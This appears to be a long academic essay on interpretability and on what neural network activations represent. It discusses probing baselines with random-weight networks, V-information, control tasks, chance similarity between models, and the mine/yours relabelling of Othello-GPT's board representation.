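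John Wentworth and Steve Petersen discuss what this would mean for researchers in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Suppose a direction in an image network responds to horses, but also to a photograph of a cow at night. A researcher who labels directions by what activates them will write "horse, or cow at night", or decide that the direction has several unrelated meanings. But if training shaped the direction to respond to horses, it means "horse" and is sometimes wrong. To find out, the researcher would have to study what training rewarded as well as what the finished network does. Wentworth does not insist that function is the right solution, but he says it addresses error, which correlation does not.

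Petersen raises a difficulty for language models. When a model writes that the earth is flat, readers know that the sentence is false. But an encyclopedia can also contain a false sentence, and that sentence is false only because people interpret it. The model may have done well by its own standard, which is predicting the next token.

The arithmetic of training supports him. In the first stage, called pre-training, the penalty for each token is

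$$L = -\ln p(\text{the token that actually came next})$$

Suppose a sentence about the capital of Australia ends with "Sydney" in 70 percent of the training texts and with "Canberra" in 30 percent. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61, while a model that gives the correct answer, Canberra, a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average penalty of 3.23. Training would therefore push the second model towards the more common but wrong answer, Sydney.

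Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives a similar example. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the news spread slowly, "Warsaw" would become the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital but would still be the right prediction of what people write.

Petersen's objection shows that a next-token predictor can write a falsehood without making an error, but not that it can never be wrong by its own standard. Suppose a story describes an animal in a dark field, the horse direction becomes active, and the model predicts "neighed" where the story has "mooed". The internal state has led to an error by the only standard the model has, and training penalises it. Conversely, as Williams points out, a model could represent a country's real capital and then give a different one because it is imitating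 a writer who is bad at geography.

One reader of the dialogue proposed explaining error by prediction, without appeal to function. On this view, taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads someone to expect to see a horse when they turn on a flashlight. This works well for a language model, which outputs explicit probabilities for tokens. For the frog the problem remains, because we still need to explain what makes one of its states a prediction of a fly rather than of a small dark shape.

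In a further stage of training for many models, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores are used to adjust the model. Williams argues that this changes the model's task. Raters reject some answers *because* they are false or unhelpful, so the meaning of an answer now helps determine which behaviors training preserves. A model trained this way can fail by saying something false, even if the sentence was a likely one.

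But the same history again allows rival functions. Training reinforced answers that the raters liked, or that the second network predicted they would like. The raters often liked answers because they were true, but where they shared a false belief, training would have favoured answers that repeated it. One can say the model's function is to give true answers or to give answers people approve of, much as one can say the frog's signal is about food or about small dark things.

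### Representation without a test for error

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) tries to show that these models have representations, without first settling such questions. Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

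Unlike Harding, Yetman does not require that a representation be able to misrepresent. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but they are still using a map. A map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who never leaves them. Yetman concludes that accurate representations lead to failure, and inaccurate ones to success, too easily for misrepresentation to be part of the test.

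The examples show that a good map can lead to failure and a bad one to success. But it is hard to say what is wrong with the bad map without saying that it misrepresents the other streets. The four conditions also leave open what the frog's signal represents. The signal carries information about flies, food and small dark moving things, and it helps the frog deal with all three. Yetman says explicitly that the account does not explain how content is fixed, so it could establish that the frog has a representation without ruling out any of these contents.

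Comparing several systems doesn't narrow down what each one represents. Landau and Keren make this point about the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that larger models increasingly treat the same inputs as similar, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared picture of reality. The cells of two healthy frogs would respond almost identically, since flies and disks excite both, but this would not show whether either frog's cell represents flies. Landau and Keren add that Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that much of the similarity between models disappeared after correcting for chance similarity, which increases with model size.

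### Maps and the territory they match

Some philosophers think that content comes from structural correspondence rather than from single signals. This is the kind of mapping between internal states and outside things that Haselager and colleagues considered for the governor. For example, rats have brain cells that each fire mainly in one place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain runs through the connections between these cells while the animal stands still, and so finds a short path to a goal it can't see.

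Correspondence is too easy to find to establish representation by itself, as the governor showed. Williams therefore asks whether the system exploits it, which requires two things. First, later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. If the shades of a person's neurons happened to mirror something in their surroundings, that would not count, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the correspondence must help explain the system's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids, but that would not explain how the frog catches flies.

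There is some evidence that language models meet the requirement about processing. Williams describes work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to its activations. Adding the same list while the model was processing "China" moved the model towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so this is at most part of how such models find capitals.

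The requirement about success is harder to test because patterns in text reflect patterns in the world, as Barenholtz's word vectors showed. A network whose activations match a map may be using the geography itself, or only patterns in how people write about places.

Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two. Researchers would adjust the activations to match the real geography more closely, then to match the statistics of the text, and see which change helped the model more. The two structures differ in places. For instance, "Nigeria" probably occurs more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. "Helped" would have to mean more accurate predictions of text for a model that has had only pre-training, and more truthful answers for one that has also learned from human ratings.

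Chen and colleagues carried out part of this experiment in 2023. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on two language models, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from its true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. So the models depended on something along those directions. But both models were only pre-trained, and they were scored on true answers instead of likely ones. Chen and colleagues also did not try the rival adjustment towards the statistics of text, so their result fits both a model that uses the layout of the world and one that uses the layout of what people write about it.

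## An untrained network whose activations can be decoded

Researchers who find a map in a language model's activations usually conclude that the model learned it during training. One way to check is to fit the same kind of probe to a network with the same design but random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so if the probe works on it too, the probe's success on the trained model is not evidence of learning.

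In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) ran this check on arithmetic, where anyone can work out which digits of a number determine which of its properties.

### One step of a Collatz sequence

Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained transformers to read the digits of a whole number $n$ and write the digits of

$$T(n) = \begin{cases} n/2 & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \\ 3n+1 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

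This is one step of a Collatz sequence. The network has an encoder, which turns the input digits into activations, and a decoder, which produces the answer from those activations. The probes read the encoder's activations in a network that worked in base 8, where 169 is written as 251 because 2 × 64 + 5 × 8 + 1 = 169.

Some properties of a number depend only on its last digit or two. In base 8, the remainder after division by 16 is the last digit, plus 8 if the digit before it is odd. For example, 169 is 251 in base 8, so its remainder is 1 + 8 = 9. The first carry when computing 3n + 1 depends only on the last digit.

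Other properties can depend on every digit. In base 8, 169 and 171 are written 251 and 253, which differ only in the last digit. But 3 × 169 + 1 is 774 in base 8, while 3 × 171 + 1 is 1002. The final 3 of 253 produces a carry that the final 1 of 251 does not. This changes each later carry, so the answer starts with 1 instead of 7.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez fitted the same kind of linear probe to four versions of each number. One was the input itself, written as a list of zeros and ones with a slot for every possible digit in every position. Another was the output of an encoder with random weights. The other two came from the trained encoder, early and late in training. The table gives the percentage of new numbers for which the probe was right. (Total carry depth is a measure of carrying across the whole number.)

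| Property | Raw digits | Random weights | Early in training (step 2,000) | Late in training (step 160,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First carry | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leading digit of the answer | 60.7 | 85.2 | 93.9 | 99.5 |
| Total carry depth | 86.3 | 90.4 | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The probe decodes the first two properties perfectly from the random encoder, and equally well when applied directly to the input, so training does not improve its accuracy on them. Someone who had tested only the trained encoder could have reported that it had learned to represent remainders.

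Training does improve the probe's accuracy on the leading digit and the total carry depth, but the random encoder's baseline is already high for both. The probe's final accuracy on the leading digit is 99.5 percent, which is far above chance but only 14 points better than the same probe on random weights. Another reason for caution is that the probe already found the leading digit 94 percent of the time at step 2,000, although the network did not generalise to new numbers until about step 44,000.

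A small language model, Pythia-160M, gave similar results. When its weights were random, a probe could recover the last digit from its activations perfectly, and the remainder after division by 16 well above chance. Pre-training raised the probe's accuracy on the remainder to 100 percent.

### Tidy features from random weights

A probe tests for a property that the researcher chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct each activation from a few directions, need no such choice, so one might expect them to be better at distinguishing a trained network from a random one. The directions have no labels, so researchers have a language model describe what activates each one, then test whether the description can be used to identify the words that activate it in new examples.

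In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the smallest trained model scored more clearly above its random copy. As a control, they gave a trained model random noise in place of each word, with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell close to chance.

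The control suggests where the features come from. In most of the random networks, as in the trained one, a word enters as the same list of numbers every time. Random weights scramble this list, but they scramble it in the same way each time, so a direction for the word survives. Fresh noise removes that consistency. Heap and colleagues make the point with a simplified network that only multiplies its input by a table of weights $W$. If the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most of $z$ near zero, then

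$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The output is again a sum of a few directions, whatever the weights are. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

The features did differ in a way that the standard scores missed. In the later layers of the trained models, directions responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. A description such as "the word *and*" scores well because it is correct and easy to test. So Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models. They mention that Karvonen and colleagues got much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones, and suggest that a concept such as a knight fork may not be present in the input as a rare, separate item the way a word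 is.

### What the input already determines

Processing cannot add information about an input, and it may not lose any either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this to question what a probe could ever show about a language model. Let $S$ be a sentence and $T$ a grammatical label for one of its words. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns $S$ into activations. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence. Then

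$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) \;=\; I(T;S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Each step to the right processes what came before it, so the information can only stay the same or fall. But the last term equals the first, so it never falls. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

This argument does not depend on training. A network with random weights would almost certainly also give different sentences different activations, so a strong enough probe could recover whatever the input determines from either the trained or the untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

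Real probes fall well short of this. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers and ignores the rest of the sentence. Probes extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText in only five of eleven languages. For Turkish, they seemed to extract 4 percent less from BERT. BERT's activations can't contain less of this information, because they determine the word, and the word determines its fastText numbers. But a probe trained on a limited number of examples could not extract all of it.

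Encryption shows how large this gap can be. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a private key can easily decrypt it. The public key determines the private one, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could work out the private key and read the message. By the measure in Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, the encrypted file therefore contains all the information in the message, even though an ordinary eavesdropper can get almost none of it.

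### Information for a limited reader

Xu and colleagues therefore define a kind of information that depends on what the reader can do. They call it V-information, where $V$ is the class of predictors that the reader may use:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

$H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in $V$ can reach with $X$ as input, and $H_V(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest that any can reach without it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, as in language-model training, with base 2 used here to give a result in bits. V-information is $H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$, the number of bits by which access to $X$ reduces the lowest average penalty.

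Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two fair coin tosses, each either 1 or −1, and $Y = x_1x_2$. $Y$ is 1 when the tosses match and −1 when they differ. A predictor that hasn't seen the tosses does best by giving each value of $Y$ a probability of one half, and its log loss is then 1 bit.

A linear predictor computes a score $s = ax_1 + bx_2 + c$ and gives $Y = 1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Its penalty is $\log_2(1+e^{-Ys})$. Raising $a$ makes it more confident that $Y = 1$ whenever $x_1 = 1$, but that is right only half the time. Being confidently wrong costs more than being confidently right saves, and the same goes for $b$ and $c$. The best linear predictor sets all three to zero and still pays 1 bit, so

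$$I_V(X \to Y) = 1 - 1 = 0 \text{ bits}$$

If the predictor can use a product term, $s = d\,x_1x_2$, the penalty is about 0.01 bits at $d = 5$ and approaches zero as $d$ grows. The V-information is then 1 − 0 = 1 bit, although the tosses have not changed.

The example is also a very small cipher, in which $x_1$ is an encrypted bit, $x_2$ is the key and $Y$ is the message. The encrypted bit alone contains no information about the message, so even a reader with unlimited computing power learns nothing from it. A linear reader who also has the key still learns nothing, but only because they cannot multiply the two.

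A random network can do part of the computation needed to decode its activations. For example, one unit might output $h = \max(0,\, 3x_1 + x_2)$. The argument is the same for any pair of nonzero weights.

 A linear predictor that sees $h$ as well as the two tosses can recover the product exactly:

$$Y = 2h - 3x_1 - x_2 - 3$$

For two tosses of 1, $h$ is 4 and the formula gives 8 − 3 − 1 − 3 = 1. For 1 and −1, $h$ is 2 and the formula gives 4 − 3 + 1 − 3 = −1. One untrained unit raises the linear V-information from 0 bits to 1. This is probably why the random encoder beat the raw digits on the leading digit, by 85 percent to 61 percent. The encoder added no information about the number, but it combined the digits in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

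V-information equals mutual information if $V$ contains every possible predictor. If $V$ contains only linear predictors of a quantity such as latitude, with a fixed spread of errors, V-information reduces to the share of variation explained multiplied by the total variation. The shares of explained variation that Barenholtz reported for word vectors were in effect measures of this kind.

V-information also differs from mutual information in that its value can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. This asymmetry reflects only how hard each prediction is, so it doesn't show which variable represents the other. With a public key, for example, it is easy to compute the encrypted file from the message but hard to recover the message from the file. The message therefore has more V-information about the file than the file has about the message, even though the file represents the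 message.

### Probes that memorise

A year before Pimentel and colleagues' paper, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised the related worry that a probe, because it learns from labelled examples, might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. They tested this with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which is the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

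| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe predicted nonsense labels almost as accurately as grammatical ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on grammar is weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

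Pimentel and colleagues rejected selectivity as a way to choose probes. The control task gives "love" the same label in every sentence, though it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. They saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising well, since people memorise much of their language too. They are right that the most accurate probe is the best one for estimating how much information a representation contains. Hewitt and Liang's method is more useful for judging how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the representation.

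Control tasks would not have caught the problem with the Collatz network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez also trained probes on random labels, and they scored at chance on every version of the numbers, including the raw digits. The test numbers were not in the probes' training data, so the probes could not have memorized their labels. A probe that read remainders from a random encoder therefore counted as highly selective. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. The random encoder's activations do encode the remainders, but so does the input.

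### Baselines in recent work

Gomezjurado Gonzalez recommends using a random network and the raw input as baselines when treating decodability as evidence of learning. Neither baseline is new. Zhang and Bowman probed untrained encoders in 2018 and found that limiting the probe's training data helped distinguish them from trained ones.

Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to rule out a particular shortcut. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control,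 by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A baseline can introduce its own errors. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that a language model had seen a benchmark's questions in training. Seen and unseen questions may also differ in topic or style, so Braun subtracted an estimate of how well a probe could separate them by those differences. That estimate depended on how Braun split the data. When Braun allowed for this variation, one result's p-value rose from 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence, to 0.0745.

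Other researchers have reversed the test by predicting activations from features. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) first decoded a speech model's activations, identifying who was speaking with 94.5 percent accuracy and which speech sound they were making with 70.3 percent. These figures do not show that the speaker has more influence on the activations, so the researchers then predicted the activations from a list of features and measured how much worse the prediction became without each one. Grammar and word identity each improved the prediction even when the other was already included. A decoding probe could easily have confused the two, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

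In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use no correct labels. They reason that training can make information easier to use without adding any, and they look for abilities that a model has but does not yet show. They took two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly afterwards, and trained both on the same answers to arithmetic problems with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it improved by 13.7 points on average and the earlier one by 2.9. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the difference must come from the models.

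### Chance similarity between large networks

Baselines matter just as much when researchers compare networks with each other, as Huh and colleagues did for their Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

One is width. Suppose two networks each process $n$ inputs, and their activations are unrelated random numbers with a variance of 1. If the networks have $d_x$ and $d_y$ activations, the expected sum of the squared covariances between them is not zero but

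$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

After scaling, this makes the similarity expected by chance grow roughly in proportion to the number of activations divided by the number of inputs. Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison using 1,024 image-caption pairs, and some networks had eight times as many activations as there were pairs.

The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 32-layer networks give 1,024. The best of 1,024 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 144.

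To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and repeat the comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They set the threshold at the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceed. They then change scores below the threshold to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

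The correction removed much of the trend for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the activations. For one common measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But it stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on whether two networks agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance agreement on that measure is about 1 percent (10 divided by 1,023), however wide the networks are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction.

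Landau and Keren describe this result as a growth in spurious correlations between activations and the properties researchers look for. However, Gröger and colleagues' proofs are about similarity between networks, and probes have a safeguard that similarity scores lack, which is testing on new examples. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on 1,000 examples, but if the labels are random it will fail on new ones. Shuffling also rules out less than a random-network baseline does. It rules out agreement by chance, but not agreement already in the inputs, such as that between an image and its caption, which describe the same scene before any network processes them.

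### Whether relative means arbitrary

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, build dependence on a reader into their definition of decodability. A class of readouts $\mathcal{R}$ decodes a property $M$ from activations $\phi$ if it contains some readout $R$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(R(\phi), M)] < \epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ measures error and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, which the average error must stay below. Decodability therefore depends on the activations, the class of readouts and the tolerance. Su and Zhang contrast decodability with encoding, which requires only that the activations carry some information about the property, regardless of the readout. A state that stores only the square of a number encodes something about the number, but no readout can recover the number's sign.

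In the Collatz table, whether the leading digit counts as decodable depends on the error tolerance. If linear probes may be wrong up to 20 percent of the time, the digit is decodable from the random encoder but not from the raw input. At 10 percent, it is decodable only from the trained encoder. Decodability also depends on how error is measured. A linear rule that outputs 1 only when both coin tosses are 1 predicts their product correctly in three cases out of four, although the linear V-information is zero.

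Decodability is therefore relative to the choice of readouts, error measure and tolerance, but it is not arbitrary. Once those are fixed, the network determines whether a quantity can be decoded, and people can be wrong about whether it can. Su and Zhang looked for information about a drone's speed towards or away from the camera in networks that classify drone videos, and found a correlation of only 0.08. But their test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the result does not show that the information was missing.

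The choice becomes arbitrary if nobody has a reason for it. A researcher who picks the tolerance after seeing the table can make the random encoder pass or fail. Allowing every possible readout is not neutral, because it makes the trained encoder, the random encoder and the raw digits equivalent, which hides the differences the researcher wanted to study.

A better reason for choosing a class of readouts is that it matches some actual reader. Someone who wants to know whether a speech model could leak a speaker's identity should use the strongest probe that an attacker might train. Someone who wants to know what the rest of the network could use should choose readouts like those that later layers can compute. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes V-information as a measure of what downstream models can exploit. Linear probes are a common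 choice because a single unit starts by computing a weighted sum, but a whole layer can compute more than that, as the unit that made the product readable shows. Even when the readouts match what later layers can compute, they show only what those layers could use, and the layers may not use it.

Only the probe decoded the activations of the untrained Collatz network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez then kept the random encoder's weights fixed and trained a new decoder on its output. With 50,000 training numbers, the decoder reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new numbers. With 1,000, it reached only 27 percent, compared with 96 percent for a decoder on a trained encoder. A probe likewise needed only a few hundred labelled numbers to decode the leading digit from the trained encoder. Training the encoder made the digits' combined effects much easier to learn from a few examples, at least at the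 one learning rate that Gomezjurado Gonzalez tried.

If content depends on a user, the random encoder's activations came to represent the digits of a number once the encoder had a decoder, even though the activations did not change. Millikan could accept this, because she starts from the system that uses a signal, and training had shaped the decoder to use these activations. Bechtel would find it harder to accept, because he requires that a representation have the function of carrying its information, and nothing had selected the random code, although training had selected a decoder that could read it.

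## A board game model and the choice of labels

A probe can only test for what its labels describe, and researchers choose the labels. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. One group of researchers found that linear probes could not read the board from the network's activations, but a second group found that linear probes could do so once the same boards were relabelled.

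In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore flip discs several squares away and in several directions.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, wrote each game as a list of squares and trained the network to predict the next one. The lists left out the colours of the pieces, and the researchers did not give the network the rules or a picture of the board. They trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 games between strong human players. The main version's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, and the other's was illegal 5.17 percent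 of the time. Before training, the rate was 93 percent.

To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move. There are four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time. Yetman takes this as good evidence that the network does not work like a look-up table, though it does not show how the network does work.

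### Probing for black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones, which were small networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe got wrong at the layer where it did best.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
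| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the random one. They seem to have detected which squares were occupied but not the colours of the discs. A game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so on average about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would get about 17 squares wrong, or 27 percent, which is almost exactly the error on the random network. As Li and colleagues point out, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, so even random weights can preserve it.

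The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained networks, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. A textbook-style overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), repeats the standard worry that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The probe cannot have done all the computing, because the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the random network. But it could still have done the last step, using simpler quantities that the trained network had computed.

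Li and colleagues then edited the activations. To change a white disc to black, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the square as black. They did this at a middle layer and every later layer, because the layer after an edit sometimes restored the original disc. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edits. On boards that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06 against 2.59.

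This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. The unreachable boards never appeared in training, yet the network's predictions followed the rules for them. The edits changed something that later layers used to compute which moves were legal.

### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that the underlying representation was simpler. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes a unit in layer 5 that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves, it responded when the colors were swapped. Black normally plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases the unit was responding to an opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's disc on E2.

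*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. It used Li and colleagues' network unchanged. The accuracy of its linear probes rose from at most 75.0 percent with the old labels to 99.6 percent with the new ones.

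To see why, let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour $c$, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = t\,m$$

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | $t$ | $m$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | player to move | 1 | 1 | black |
| black | opponent | 1 | −1 | white |
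| white | player to move | −1 | 1 | white |
| white | opponent | −1 | −1 | black |

Suppose the activations contain one direction for $t$ and another for $m$. A linear probe cannot recover colour from those two directions, for the same reason it could not recover the product of two coin tosses. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probe did.

The argument applies only if no unit in the network has already combined $t$ and $m$ in a way that makes colour linearly readable. The poor linear scores suggest that this network mostly doesn't combine them.

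Nanda also found that a black-or-white probe works almost perfectly when trained and tested only on odd-numbered moves, where "black" and "mine" are the same label. The same probe works reasonably well on even-numbered moves if its answers are reversed.

Nanda and colleagues intervened by adding a probe's direction to the activations at every layer. Changing a square from "yours" to "mine" left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Changing a square to "empty", as if nobody had played there, left an average of 0.02. They also found attention heads that attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

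### What the observer chose

The researchers devised both sets of labels, which carry the same information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. The jump in accuracy from 75 to 99.6 percent shows only that a weighted sum can recover one set better than the other, not which set the network uses. Later layers could multiply turn by ownership, as the nonlinear probe apparently did, and then use the colours.

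Interventions help answer the question because they test what later layers do. When black is to move, adding the "mine" direction for a square amounts to adding "black", so a test on black's turns alone could not distinguish the two labels. On white's turns, adding the direction produces predictions that fit a board with a white disc on that square, whereas they would fit a board with a black disc if later layers used the direction as "black". If the direction had worked for only one of the players, a sample with both players' turns would have averaged well over one error instead of 0.10.

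An intervention's success is not enough to choose the labels, though. Li and colleagues' edits used "black" and "white" and worked almost as well. But their method computed a new change for each position, so it could push the activations in opposite directions on black's and white's turns. With "mine" and "yours", one fixed change works for both players.

The rules of Othello explain why. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A network that only has to predict legal moves therefore has to distinguish the discs of the player to move from the opponent's, but it does not need their colours. In the terms used for the frog and the governor, the later layers are the user. The researchers chose which labels to try, but the ownership labels worked better because they match the information those layers need.

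Nanda and colleagues draw a more sceptical lesson. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". But the example seems to support a different conclusion, that the more natural description may depend on the layer using the value, which is different from depending on the observer. Newton's law divides by the squared distance, so a later layer that computes the force can use the unit's value directly. A layer that needed the distance itself would have to take a square root.

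Still, later computation does not settle every choice of description. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, returned to the same network. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 unrelated directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. Their probe instead learns one list of numbers for each square and one for each of the three contents, together with a rule for combining them. It was also about 99 percent accurate, with little more than half as many adjustable numbers. They could recover the ordinary probes' directions from it, and interventions based on either description left almost no errors. So the interventions favour "mine" over "black", but they do not say whether the network has 192 separate features or a structured combination of squares and owners. (A small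 network discussed later shows how far such rival causal descriptions can go.)

### One board or many local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves at once. An ordinary Othello program would start with the opening position and update the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this because it has eight layers, a game can last 60 moves, and a transformer cannot feed the finished board for one move back into its early layers for the next.

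The model seems to do this partly with rules that each cover a small part of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe an early unit, found in 2024, that follows such a rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. The rule is only a good guess, because it does not take into account who owned B4 and C4 before the move.

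Singh and colleagues looked for similar rules throughout the network. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the unit's activation from up to four yes-or-no facts about the board, such as whether a certain square is empty. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 units. Replacing these units with their trees kept the network's predictions accurate, while removing the units made the predictions much less accurate.

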